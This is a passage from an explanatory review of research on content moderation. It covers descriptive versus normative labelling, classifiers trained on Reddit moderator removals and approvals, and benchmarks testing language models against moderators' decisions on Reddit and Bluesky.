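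Differences in age and gender between the groups did not explain the gap, although only some workers supplied these details. Differences in effort are harder to rule out, because the normative task took longer and the researchers paid slightly more for it. Those workers may have looked at each item more carefully.

### What the classifiers learned

The researchers next trained classifiers on each set of labels. They used ResNet-50, an image model, for the three sets of photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. Each classifier learned to predict the violation and the three features together. The researchers trained the classifiers on about 60% of the items, chose settings on 10%, and tested on the remaining 30%, using normative labels as the reference.

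Classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate under all four codes and produced more false positives. Accuracy fell more on items where the normative group disagreed. Switching from normative to descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as deliberately corrupting 20% to 40% of the normative labels, or removing 50% to 95% of the normative training data. A developer with verdicts on a small part of a collection could therefore do as well as one with descriptions of all of it, at least with collections of this size.

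The results for comments were again less certain. ALBERT's performance varied considerably between training runs, and for some models the loss of accuracy was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Switching from descriptive to normative labels improved ALBERT's performance by 5.5%, while keeping the descriptive labels and using BERT, a larger model, improved performance by 2.1%. This suggests that changing the labels helped more than using a larger model, but the comparison was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

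The classifiers may have widened the gap between the descriptive and normative labels. The labels differed by less than 8 points on average, but the classifier trained on descriptive labels predicted violations more often than the one trained on normative labels, by 13.5 points among comments that mention men and 14.6 points among comments that mention women. A threshold could account for this. If 53% of workers call a comment a violation in one condition and 47% in the other, the labels are only 6 points apart, but classifiers that learn them perfectly and use a threshold of 0.5 will make opposite decisions.

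Raising the threshold cannot fully correct the harshness, because descriptive labels do not overstate violations by the same amount on every item. Normative shares often fell outside the range that the descriptive shares would predict, and were usually lower. Suppose 60% of workers find each of two comments obscene, but 55% would call the first a violation and only 30% the second. A classifier that has learned only how often people find such comments obscene gives both the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

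A classifier does not always do better when its training and test labels were collected in the same way. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 people labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using five layouts that put the two questions on the same screen or on different screens and varied their order. The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the layouts, but BERT classifiers trained on labels from one layout did no better on test labels from that layout than on test labels from the others. In all five layouts, people judged whether a feature was present, not whether a tweet broke a rule.

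### Why verdicts might be more lenient

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people see wrongly finding a violation as a more serious mistake than wrongly calling a comment obscene, because the first may harm the commenter while the second only misdescribes the comment. If workers think about the consequences only when they give a verdict, they will decide doubtful cases in the commenter's favour in the normative condition but not in the descriptive one.

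This can be written as a decision rule. Let *q* be the probability, in a worker's view, that a comment is obscene. Let *a* be the cost of flagging an acceptable comment and *b* the cost of passing an obscene one. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*a* and passing has an expected cost of *qb*, so she should flag the comment if

*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If a wrongful flag and a miss are equally bad, she flags a comment when *q* is above 0.5. If a wrongful flag is twice as bad as a miss, she flags it only when *q* is above 0.67. In the second case, she would describe a comment with a *q* of 0.6 as obscene but would not find a violation.

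The consequences of mistakes may explain the gap, but this remains a hypothesis. In *Study*, a 2023 MIT News article, Zewe quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team did not explicitly test why the gap arises. The hypothesis predicts the largest gaps on doubtful items, which fits the results for meals but not for comments. A more direct test would vary the penalty. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should be wider when a violation leads to a ban than when it leads to a warning.

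People may also read a rule in light of its purpose. A worker might find a mild swear word obscene but think the forum's rule is meant for something worse. She has no doubt about the fact, so a more certain description would not change her verdict. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) found this kind of flexibility outside moderation. Each of the study's 303 participants read one of six versions of a story about a shirt company that accepted returns only in original condition. In one version, the customer's shirt had arrived torn. Participants who read it had no need to wonder whether the shirt was in its original condition, but 72.7% of them would have processed the return. They were asked what to do, which goes a step further than asking whether the policy had been violated.

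Ordinary users also distinguish between how toxic a comment is and whether it should be removed. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) reanalysed a large survey in which people rated online comments, taken from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). Women were slightly more likely than men to want a comment removed, though they did not rate the same comments as more toxic.

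A lenient verdict may be wrong. If a forum bans all obscene language, a worker who finds a comment obscene and passes it has arguably misapplied the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that their workers were not obviously making mistakes, and that many human institutions do not settle the facts before reaching a judgement. Juries usually return a verdict without reporting what they found, and many officials give reasons only if someone challenges their decision. A platform could still choose descriptive labels because it wants stricter enforcement than its moderators provide, but it could not then claim that the model reproduces their decisions.

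### Opinions, criteria and verdicts

The word "descriptive" has another meaning in research on labelling. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call a project descriptive if it encourages raters to give their own opinions, and prescriptive if it asks them to set those opinions aside and apply one written standard. They argue that a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive data, that a researcher studying how people see hate speech needs descriptive data, and that projects that never choose between the two produce labels poorly suited to either use.

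The experiment used 200 tweets on which earlier annotators had split two to one. Sixty crowd workers were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, and each group received a different prompt.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
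| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People agreed much more when they had the detailed guidelines, but with the short definition they disagreed as much as when they gave their own opinions. Even the high agreement figure measures only how consistently workers applied the guidelines. A platform's own policy staff might have applied them differently.

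Röttger and colleagues distinguish raters by whose standard they use, while Balagopalan and colleagues distinguish them by whether they judge a feature or a violation. The two distinctions can be combined in four kinds of question:

| | Is a feature present? | Is there something to act on? |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own standard | Is this comment obscene? | Should the site remove this comment? |
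| A written standard | Does this comment meet our definition of obscenity? | Does this comment violate the forum's rule? |

A moderator's usual question is in the bottom right. Balagopalan and colleagues class both paradigms in the earlier paper as descriptive, because neither asks workers to judge whether a post violates a policy. The difference between describing a post and judging a violation is slight when the criteria come from a platform's own rules, since a worker who says that a post meets them has almost said that it breaks a rule. But she may not know that her answer could lead to the post's removal, and according to the cost-of-error hypothesis, knowing this makes people lenient.

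Prescriptive labelling is still in use. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2026 study of hate speech on Twitter, 36 annotators sorted tweets into categories such as hate speech and neutral content, using a coding scheme based on the platform's Hateful Conduct Policy. Their labels therefore show whether a tweet fitted the policy's definition, which is the bottom-left question in the table. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they relied on for each item, since most projects lose this information. This would make labels easier to update when one guideline changes. The reasons in the normative condition could also help with this.

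Detailed guidelines might also narrow the gap between descriptions and verdicts, though neither experiment tested this. The four invented codes did not say how large a dog had to be or which words were obscene, so workers could easily give the benefit of the doubt. A list of banned words would leave less room for doubt, but it could not remove leniency based on the rule's purpose.

### From crowd workers to moderators

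The experiment with the four codes is only indirect evidence about moderation on platforms. Its workers had no policy training and no experience with appeals, and they knew that nobody would lose a post or an account. Professional moderators might be less lenient because they apply a rule hundreds of times a day, or more lenient because they see what happens to people whose posts they remove. Zewe reports that the researchers wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication that replaces the workers with professional moderators or prompted language models.

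Only one of the four codes concerned text, and it produced some of the weakest effects. The classifiers were small and learned from 2,000 items per code, whereas TikTok's annotators have labelled millions of videos for a single issue. But more data and a larger classifier would not remove a consistent difference between the two kinds of label, because the classifier would learn the descriptive answers more exactly.

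The sample also exaggerates how often the question matters, because the researchers looked for arguable items and most posts on a live service are not arguable. The effect can still be important when violations are rare. Suppose one comment in 20 on a forum is arguable, and descriptive labels raise the share of violations among these comments by 8 percentage points. The forum would then remove an extra 0.4% of all comments. If its moderators currently remove 2%, removals would rise by a fifth.

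A platform should worry more if its labels come from crowd workers, who mostly supply descriptions, than if they come from moderation logs or trained reviewers, which supply verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues cite Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, as an example of a model trained on factual labels and used to enforce rules against toxic content. They strongly suspect that using factual labels this way is standard practice but could not prove it, because companies disclose little about how they collect labels. They recommend that developers publish the exact prompts that labellers saw, and that anyone deploying a classifier test it on verdicts from the setting where it will be used.

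### Language models that read the rule

A prompt can give a language model the rule itself, so nobody has to infer a violation from a list of features. But the model may treat the rule as a checklist, as a keyword bot does when it removes posts that a moderator would have kept. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that models flag too much when given only label names.

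Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets that people had labelled in the five-layout experiment. Changing the task design, such as asking about hate speech and offensive language together or separately, shifted the share of tweets the models flagged roughly twice as much as changing the layout had shifted the share people flagged. All the designs asked about features, so the experiment does not show whether language models would also become more lenient when asked for a verdict.

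DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that, in ten everyday scenarios, language models from four companies nearly always enforced the stated policy, even when most people would have made an exception. In one scenario, a friend had asked for flour costing no more than $10, and the shop charged $10.01. Of the people given this price, 92.3% would have bought the flour, while the models mostly refused. Asking the models to reason through the ethics first barely helped. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, and none of the scenarios involved moderation.

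In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), however, language models' judgements about violations depended on both the text and the purpose of a rule, as people's do, although in some cases the models gave the text more weight.

Training on human decisions made the models less strict. Before training, GPT-4o's refusal rate differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. Training on people's yes-or-no answers cut the difference to 29.3 points, and training on 50 people's written explanations cut it to 15.9. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started at 37.4 points, came closer to people when trained on yes-or-no answers from all 303 participants (16.2 points) than when trained on their explanations (21.9 points). Versions of Gemini trained on explanations for one scenario differed from people by 15.8 points on the other nine, so they had learned something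 more general than the right answer to one case. However, a refusal rate close to people's does not show that a model makes exceptions for the same reasons.

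## Tests against moderators' recorded decisions

Moderators' logs record decisions about real users, so they are closer than labelling experiments to the decisions a platform wants a model to reproduce. Most published tests against these decisions use Reddit, where some communities (subreddits) have made their moderation logs public. The models' scores depend heavily on which comments the researchers compare with the removed ones.

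### Learning from removals

Normally only a subreddit's moderators can read its moderation log, so researchers first reconstructed removals without it. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, built a collection that several later studies use. According to *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), they recorded comments as users posted them, checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed, and recovered the text from their own copy. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they collected about 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits. The collection contains no approvals, because outsiders cannot see them.

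*Crossmod* (2019) describes a moderation tool that combines several classifiers trained on past removals. The developers interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits before building it, then tested it on simulated live conversations from two large subreddits. According to *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025), the classifiers learned from 100 subreddits, so the tool can work in communities that have no moderation history of their own.

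*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) reports that, in that work, moderators said they would have removed 95% of the flagged comments that had stayed online. A test against the original removals would have counted all of Crossmod's flags on these comments as false positives.

### Comments that nobody reviewed

Missing approvals also distort what a classifier learns. For example, a forum might receive 10,000 comments in a week, of which user reports and keyword filters bring 400 to the moderators. The moderators remove 200 and approve 200, and nobody reviews the other 9,600. Insults often prompt reports, so 60% of the removed comments and 50% of the approved ones might contain an insult, compared with only 5% of the unreviewed ones.

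An engineer who cannot see the approvals trains a classifier on removed and never-reviewed comments, and it learns to remove insults. On an equal mix of removed and never-reviewed comments, it correctly removes 60% of the first group and keeps 95% of the second, for an accuracy of 77.5%. On an equal mix of removed and approved comments, its accuracy is only 55%, because it removes half of the approved comments. Insults in this forum predict well whether a comment will reach a moderator but poorly what the moderator will decide.

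In *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, Samory (2021) measured this effect with real approvals. The data covered more than two years and came from 49 English-language subreddits that had invited a bot to publish their logs. Samory excluded comments shorter than 50 characters and comments on which moderators had taken opposite actions.

The approved comments included sarcasm, swearing, arguments about race and gender, and complaints about the moderators. In toxicity, anger and swearing, they fell between the never-reviewed comments and the removed ones, generally closer to the removed ones. In overall meaning, however, they were closer to the removed comments than to the never-reviewed ones in only a third to a half of the subreddits, depending on how Samory matched the comments. The approved comments also received the best votes from users.

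Samory then trained simple classifiers on word frequencies, separately for each subreddit, and tested them on equal numbers of kept and removed comments, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Training data | Median accuracy, removed vs never reviewed | Median accuracy, removed vs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Removed and never-reviewed comments | 74% | 58% |
| Removed and approved comments | 60% | 66% |

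Classifiers trained on never-reviewed comments scored 16 points lower when separating removed comments from approved ones. Training on approved comments recovered half of that loss. The other half remained because approved and removed comments are harder to tell apart, regardless of the training data.

The classifiers trained on never-reviewed comments kept only 46% of the comments that moderators had approved and removed the other 54%. Together with their accuracy of 58%, this implies that they removed roughly 70% of the comments that moderators had removed, so they could tell the two groups apart slightly better than chance.

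Approved comments with swear words, sexual references or the word "you" were more likely to be misclassified, though all the features Samory examined explained only a small part of the variation. Training on substitutes for the missing approvals helped little. The best substitutes were never-reviewed comments with very poor user votes and those most similar to removed comments. Either kind raised the share of approved comments kept to 54% or 53%, and accuracy to 59%.

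How much this matters depends on what the classifier is used for. If it screens everything users post, most of its input will resemble the comments moderators never reviewed, so the 74% is the more relevant figure, although live traffic contains far fewer violations. If it replaces moderators in the queue of reported comments, it has to separate approvals from removals, and a high score on the screening task is poor evidence that it can do so.

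### Language models given a community's rules

Kumar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced, with the description and rules of each of 95 subreddits and asked whether it would remove a given comment. For each subreddit they used 500 removed comments from the 2016–17 collection and 500 that had stayed online.

In the median subreddit, accuracy was 63.7%, precision 83% and recall 39.8%. Moderators had usually removed the comments that the model flagged, but the model missed most removals. An earlier release of the model, from March 2023, had a median recall of 63% and a precision of 75%. Nothing else in the experiment had changed, so a moderator who relied on the model would have seen it become much more lenient within about three months.

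Accuracy varied widely between communities. It was 81.5% on r/movies but only 38.5% on r/askscience, where people discuss science with experts and a decision can require knowledge that the comment does not contain. On r/askscience the model flagged very few comments, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.11. That would give an accuracy of about 55% on an even split of removed and kept comments. Accuracy fell below the 50% expected from a coin toss because about two-thirds of the comments scored there must have been removals.

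The rules given to the model may also have differed from the ones the moderators applied. Kumar and colleagues downloaded the rules from Reddit for the study, years after the moderators had made their decisions, and some communities may have rewritten their rules in the meantime.

Some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been errors in the log. Two raters examined 244 disagreements between the model and moderators on r/worldnews. They sided with the model on 48% of the comments that it flagged but moderators left up, and on 16% of those that moderators removed but it did not flag. Moderators had left up one comment that called another user an idiot, with an expletive, although the subreddit bans personal attacks.

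The researchers repeated the experiment on 62 subreddits over five weeks in late 2023, this time with comments in their natural proportions. Moderators removed only 2% of comments on average.

| Measure (average) | Even split | Live proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Recall | 43% | 29% |
| Precision | 83% | 6.2% |
| ROC AUC | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The higher accuracy is unimpressive, because a model that removed nothing would have reached about 98%. A precision of 6.2% means moderators had removed about one in 16 of the flagged comments, which is three times the base rate. The true share of violations among the flagged comments may be higher, because moderators had probably never reviewed many of the ones that stayed up.

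Kumar and colleagues also retested 4,131 replies that had been misclassified in the live test, this time including the comment each one answered. This corrected 35% of the errors, including 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the false negatives. The retest covered only errors, so it does not show how often the added context would have turned a correct decision into a wrong one.

*LLM-Mod* (2024) tested the same model on 744 posts and found it similarly lenient. The model passed 92.3% of the acceptable posts but flagged only 43.1% of the violating ones. It caught "what if" questions in a history community that bans hypotheticals. But in a community where people must hold and explain the views they post, it passed a post presenting a friend's opinion that the poster did not hold.

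These figures are a poor measure of agreement with moderators, because the posts did not come from a moderation log. The researchers assumed that 600 popular posts were acceptable. They selected or wrote some of the 144 violating posts and generated the rest with ChatGPT. They avoided violations that a keyword would reveal. Only two subreddits had posts of both kinds, so the two percentages come largely from different communities.

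### Models trained on a community's removals

A model trained on a community's own decisions does better than one given only its rules. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on 8,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits, half of which moderators had removed. The best model averaged 77.9% accuracy. GPT-4o, a much larger model that was given the rules and the preceding comment but was not trained on the decisions, averaged 65.8%. The small models found far more of the removed comments, while the large ones had higher precision. Adding two or four past decisions to GPT-4o's prompt changed its results only slightly.

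The trained models had learned moderation practices specific to a community. On r/changemyview, users award a "delta" to a person who changes the user's mind. The models removed very short comments, such as "!delta rip", that moderators had left up in the test data. Moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data, and the community had a rule against misusing deltas. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models were right and that the moderators had probably overlooked these comments.

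The comparison comments in this study were again ones that had stayed online, rather than ones moderators had approved. The small models may therefore have outperformed GPT-4o partly because they learned what attracts a moderator's attention, which GPT-4o could not learn from a list of rules. Accuracy also ranged from about 91% on r/changemyview to about 60% on r/AskReddit, so the average does not describe either community well.

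More recent work suggests that a classifier can reproduce many removal decisions using little more than surface features of the text. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict post removals in two groups of subreddits, one about writing and books, the other about humour. The full models scored about 0.81 and 0.88, while models that used only short strings of characters scored 0.76 and 0.81. Earlier scores had been higher because the date of collection revealed which posts had been removed. A model can use any such difference between removed and surviving posts, even if no moderator considered it.

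### When moderators overrule each other

Alipour and colleagues studied the comments on which moderators took opposite actions, which Samory had set aside. They used five years of public logs from 24 subreddits, which recorded 4,272,178 approvals and removals of about 3.7 million comments and posts. The logs listed 783 human moderators and 67 bots, and the bots took 44% of the actions. The researchers discarded everything after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, in case language models had begun to influence moderation.

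A case consists of a comment and every action that moderators took on it. It counts as disputed if at least two moderators acted on it and their actions included both an approval and a removal. In one example, a bot removed a comment because of a filtered word, a human moderator restored it, and a second human removed it again. For scoring, the last action counts as the correct decision.

Disputed cases account for 578,251 actions, or 13.54% of the total. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one in seven cases, but the percentage is a share of actions. Each disputed case contains at least two actions, so there are at most about 289,000 disputed cases, or 8% of the comments and posts in the logs.

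Neither percentage measures how often moderators disagree, because a case counts as disputed only when a second moderator looks at it and acts. The undisputed cases averaged barely more than one action each, so "undisputed" usually means that one moderator or bot decided and nobody intervened. The share of disagreements could have been much higher if a second person had judged every case independently.

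Many of the disputes began with a bot. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95.5% of the time, whereas humans who acted first approved it 68.7% of the time. In 93.5% of the sequences that started with a bot and ended with a human, a human approved the comment directly after the bot removed it. One bot, enforcing a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren". Another, filtering for racism, removed a user's joke about being a fellow "europoor". The humans who restored such comments were correcting a crude tool's mistakes, and these cases are not evidence that the rule was difficult to apply.

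The share of disputes that bots caused is less clear. In one breakdown, 46% of disputed cases involved a bot and 54% involved only humans. In another, 87% began with a bot and ended with a human. These figures can't both describe the same set of cases. The first breakdown may count actions and the second cases, but then disputes among humans would need to contain many times more actions, on average, than disputes with bots.

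In 11,587 pairs of opposing actions by two human moderators, the moderator who reversed a decision had served on average 51 days longer than the one who had made it (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. However, senior moderators may also feel freer to overrule others, and the difference in length of service does not show who was right. The average difference is also small, given that some of these moderators had joined as early as 2012.

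Moderators or bots had recorded a usable reason for only 594,000 of the comments. Among these, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Harassment and brigading, in which users of one community descend on another to disrupt it, were also more common among disputed cases. Violations of format rules, such as minimum lengths, were mostly undisputed. Trolling is harder to judge than length because a moderator has to infer the commenter's intent.

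### How much the text reveals

Disputed cases could be harder for models because the comment itself contains few clues to the decision. To test this, Alipour and colleagues used pointwise V-information (PVI), which measures how much a comment's text helps a particular type of model predict the recorded decision. For comment *x* and decision *y*,

PVI = log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*) − log₂ *p*(*y*).

The first probability is the one a trained classifier gives the recorded decision after reading the comment. The second is that decision's share of the training data, the best estimate available without reading the comment. With equal numbers of approvals and removals, the second probability is 0.5. If the classifier gives the recorded decision a probability of 0.9, the PVI is log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5 = 0.85. At 0.5, the text has not helped and the PVI is 0. At 0.2, the text has made the classifier's prediction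 worse and the PVI is −1.32.

The researchers drew 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed. Each half contained 250 approvals and 250 removals. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on four-fifths of the cases at a time and measured PVI on the rest. One obscene and homophobic outburst that moderators removed had a PVI of 0.91, which means the classifier gave removal a probability of about 94%. Moderators also removed the sentence "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment", which had a PVI of −2.89, or a probability of about 7%. Nothing in the sentence explains its removal, so the reason was probably in the thread or the user's history.

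Disputes among humans had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions across almost the whole range, so their text gave less information about the decision. PVI was higher for disputes involving a bot than for these undisputed decisions. A wrongly filtered comment is often plainly harmless, and a classifier can recognise that as easily as the moderator who restored it.

### Scores on disputed cases

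Alipour and colleagues then gave six prompted language models the same 24,000 cases. Each model received the comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals.

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only | Undisputed, with a bot |
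|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Deciding by coin toss would score about 0.5. If half the cases are removals, a coin toss would catch half of them, and half of the cases it removed would be correct, so precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.5 for removals, and likewise for approvals. Llama 70B, the best model overall, scored about the same as a coin toss on disputes among humans. With the same split of cases, a model that removes everything gets an F1 of 0.67 for removals and 0 for approvals, an average of 0.33. Scores near 0.4 can therefore arise when a model gives the same answer to most cases.

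The columns are not entirely comparable, because the researchers balanced approvals and removals among all disputed cases and among all undisputed ones, but not within each column. Most disputes with bots end in approval, so in a balanced sample the disputes among humans probably lean towards removal. A model that tends to approve would therefore score higher on disputes with bots than on disputes among humans, even if it were equally good at judging both. An uneven mix hardly changes the score of a coin toss, which would still be about 0.48 if 70% of the cases had the same outcome.

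The models also scored low on human decisions that no moderator had contradicted. Even with the rules, they were only about a tenth of a point above chance. These cases require separating approvals from removals, which Samory had found very difficult. Samory's word-counting classifiers reached a median accuracy of 66% on that task after training on each community's decisions, though in a different set of subreddits.

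A regression on 13,271 human actions in disputed cases examined when Llama 70B agreed with the individual moderator. For a removal of average clarity by a moderator of average experience, the estimated chance of agreement was about 53%. The other estimates show how this changes:

- For a comment whose PVI was two standard deviations higher, it was about 65%.
- For a moderator whose experience was two standard deviations greater, it was about 56%.
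- For an approval instead of a removal, it was about 49%.
- From one subreddit to another, it typically varied between 46% and 60%.

The clarity of a comment's text affected the model's agreement with moderators more than the moderator's experience or the type of decision did, and about as much as the community did. The effect of clarity is partly built into its measure, PVI, which is based on how well one language model predicts the final decision from the comment. The regression therefore mainly shows that decisions that were easy for one model to predict were also easy for a second. The effect of experience is small and could mean that senior moderators follow the written rules more closely or that they handle different cases.

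When two humans disagree, any decision contradicts one of them, so the agreement ceiling also keeps the figure near 50%. For these cases, the regression can show which person's decisions the model tends to match, but not how good its judgement is.

### Reasons for the low scores

The models saw one comment and a list of rules, while the moderators could also consult the thread and the user's history. Trolling and brigading are particularly hard to recognise from a single comment. To find out how much the missing context matters, researchers could give moderators from another community only the comment and the rules, and see whether they match the recorded decisions more often than the models do.

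Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the entire thread under review. If moderators close a discussion and later restore it, the log contains a removal and an approval for comments that nobody judged individually. If any such comments entered the test sample, no model could predict their outcomes from their text.

Counting the last action as correct reasonably captures the community's final decision, and it works well when a human has restored a comment that a bot removed by mistake. When two human moderators disagree, however, the last decision may just be that of the more senior moderator or the one who looked later. A model that matched the first moderator's decision would be marked wrong even if most of the team would have agreed with it.

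The written rules may be incomplete too. *Decoding the Rule Book* found that ChatGPT predicted removals no better when given a subreddit's rules than when given only its name. If moderators rely on unwritten criteria, a model that follows the written rules will often contradict their decisions.

The 24 subreddits are an unusual sample. Their moderators chose to publish their logs, and most of the subreddits are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy, r/socialism and r/moderatepolitics. A community about knitting or software might have fewer ambiguous comments, and models might score higher on it. The decisions are also at least four years old.

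Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are intrinsically harder and that more capable models may not be enough to resolve them. They prefer to send such cases to experienced moderators or to a panel, as the Venire system does. That may be sensible for disputes over what a community should allow. But the PVI evidence comes from one older model that read only the comments. If the missing information is in the thread, giving a model the thread could make many of these cases easier.

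### Newer tests

Several benchmarks from 2026 test newer models, including *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, which uses posts from Bluesky. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the Reddit log studies. It contains 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 Reddit communities in nine languages and includes the context surrounding each comment. The model has to name the rule the comment breaks or answer that it breaks none.

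More context and a newer model did not produce high scores. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026), GPT-5.2 gives exactly the right answer on 54% to 58% of PluRule's comments. Always answering "no rule broken" would score 50%, because each violation is paired with a comment from the same discussion that counts as compliant. The test is stricter than deciding between approval and removal, since a model that correctly spots a violation but names the wrong rule gets no credit.

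Training on moderators' decisions again appears to help. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify which rule had been broken, using data from Reddit and public moderation logs from Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. The models did better than earlier specialised systems and also worked on communities and rules outside their training data. A model can therefore learn something about how moderators apply rules in general, as well as the habits of a single team.

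## Benchmarks comparing written rules with past decisions

A language model can be prompted with a written policy or with examples of past decisions. Published results conflict on which brings the model closer to human decisions, and the choice of examples may explain much of the conflict.

### Four thousand posts from Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* introduces ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many of them with images. Bluesky publishes its posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them. Six of the nine labels for harmful posts, such as "porn" and "self-harm", require a score from Hive, a commercial image classifier, that passes a fixed threshold. Human moderators assign the other three: "rude", "intolerance" and "threat".

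The researchers collected four subsets of 1,000 posts each.

| Subset | Source of the posts | Unsafe, according to the researchers | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All posts | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | Posts with one of the nine labels, in equal numbers | 83.7% | 100% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | 0% |
| Safe | Verified organisations, such as news media and universities | 0% | 0% |

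The researchers assigned the reference labels themselves, and these differ from the labels of Bluesky's moderators on about one in six of the moderated posts. Two researchers judged every post separately against Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled the disagreements they could not resolve through discussion. Cohen's kappa between the first two was 0.81 over all 4,000 posts.

Agreement was much weaker on the random posts. The two researchers initially disagreed on 31 of them, more than they finally judged unsafe. If each had flagged about 30 posts, they would have had only 14 or 15 in common, and scoring one researcher's labels against the other's would give an F1 of about 0.5. A model is therefore unlikely to score close to 1 on this subset.

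### Rules and examples on the same posts

The researchers gave the models instructions in increasing detail. The shortest version contained only one-sentence definitions of the labels. Longer versions added Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for moderation, or detailed rules about what each label covers, or both. Bluesky does not publish the rules its moderators follow, so the researchers reconstructed them, mostly by having a language model draft them from Hive's documentation.

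With definitions alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the researchers had. The detailed rules included exceptions, such as one for crude language about a situation rather than a person. These rules roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%.

For the comparison with past decisions, the prompt kept the short definitions and added ten examples of each label, taken from posts Bluesky had labelled, plus ten safe posts from organisations. The models did best with "prototypical" examples, the posts closest to the average for their label.

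| System | Random posts, full rules | Random posts, examples | Near-moderated posts, full rules | Near-moderated posts, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Bluesky's own system had an F1 of 0.22 on the random posts. It scored 0 on the near-moderated posts, but only because the researchers had chosen posts that it had not labelled.

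Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts (2.7%) were unsafe, though an appendix to the paper gives the share as 2.4%, which fits the published scores better. If 24 posts were unsafe, Gemini found 16 of them with either the rules or the examples, and wrongly flagged 13 safe posts with the rules and 14 with the examples. The difference between the scores of 0.60 and 0.59 therefore comes from one wrongly flagged post. The 95% confidence interval for a recall of 16 out of 24 is about 0.47 to 0.82, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between rules and examples.

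Bluesky's system found three of the 24 and made no false flags. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but part of it may arise because Bluesky doesn't label a rude post until a moderator sees it, whereas the models examined every post.

Scores on the moderated posts are even less informative about the models. All four models in the main comparison scored 0.92 with the full rules, but flagging every post would have scored 0.91.

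Showing the models the past violations most similar to the post under review produced the worst results. Across ten models, they flagged 28.7% of safe random posts when given the most similar examples, compared with 13.6% when given prototypical ones. In many of the additional errors, the models wrongly called a post rude. The researchers suspect that the models matched superficial words and images. The selection may also have encouraged flagging, because a sarcastic post about politics would appear beside rude posts about politics, while the safe examples all came from organisations and included no borderline post that a moderator had approved.

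With examples, Gemma also took over six times as long per post as it did with the full rules, and GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much. In 22 of 27 cases where Gemma cleared a moderated post under the rules but flagged it with examples, the researchers' labels supported clearing it.

Llama Guard 4, a safety model that Meta trained from its general model Llama 4 Scout to screen chatbot prompts and replies, did worse than Scout. On the random posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.44 for Scout with that policy. Llama Guard often missed targeted insults even though the policy covered them.

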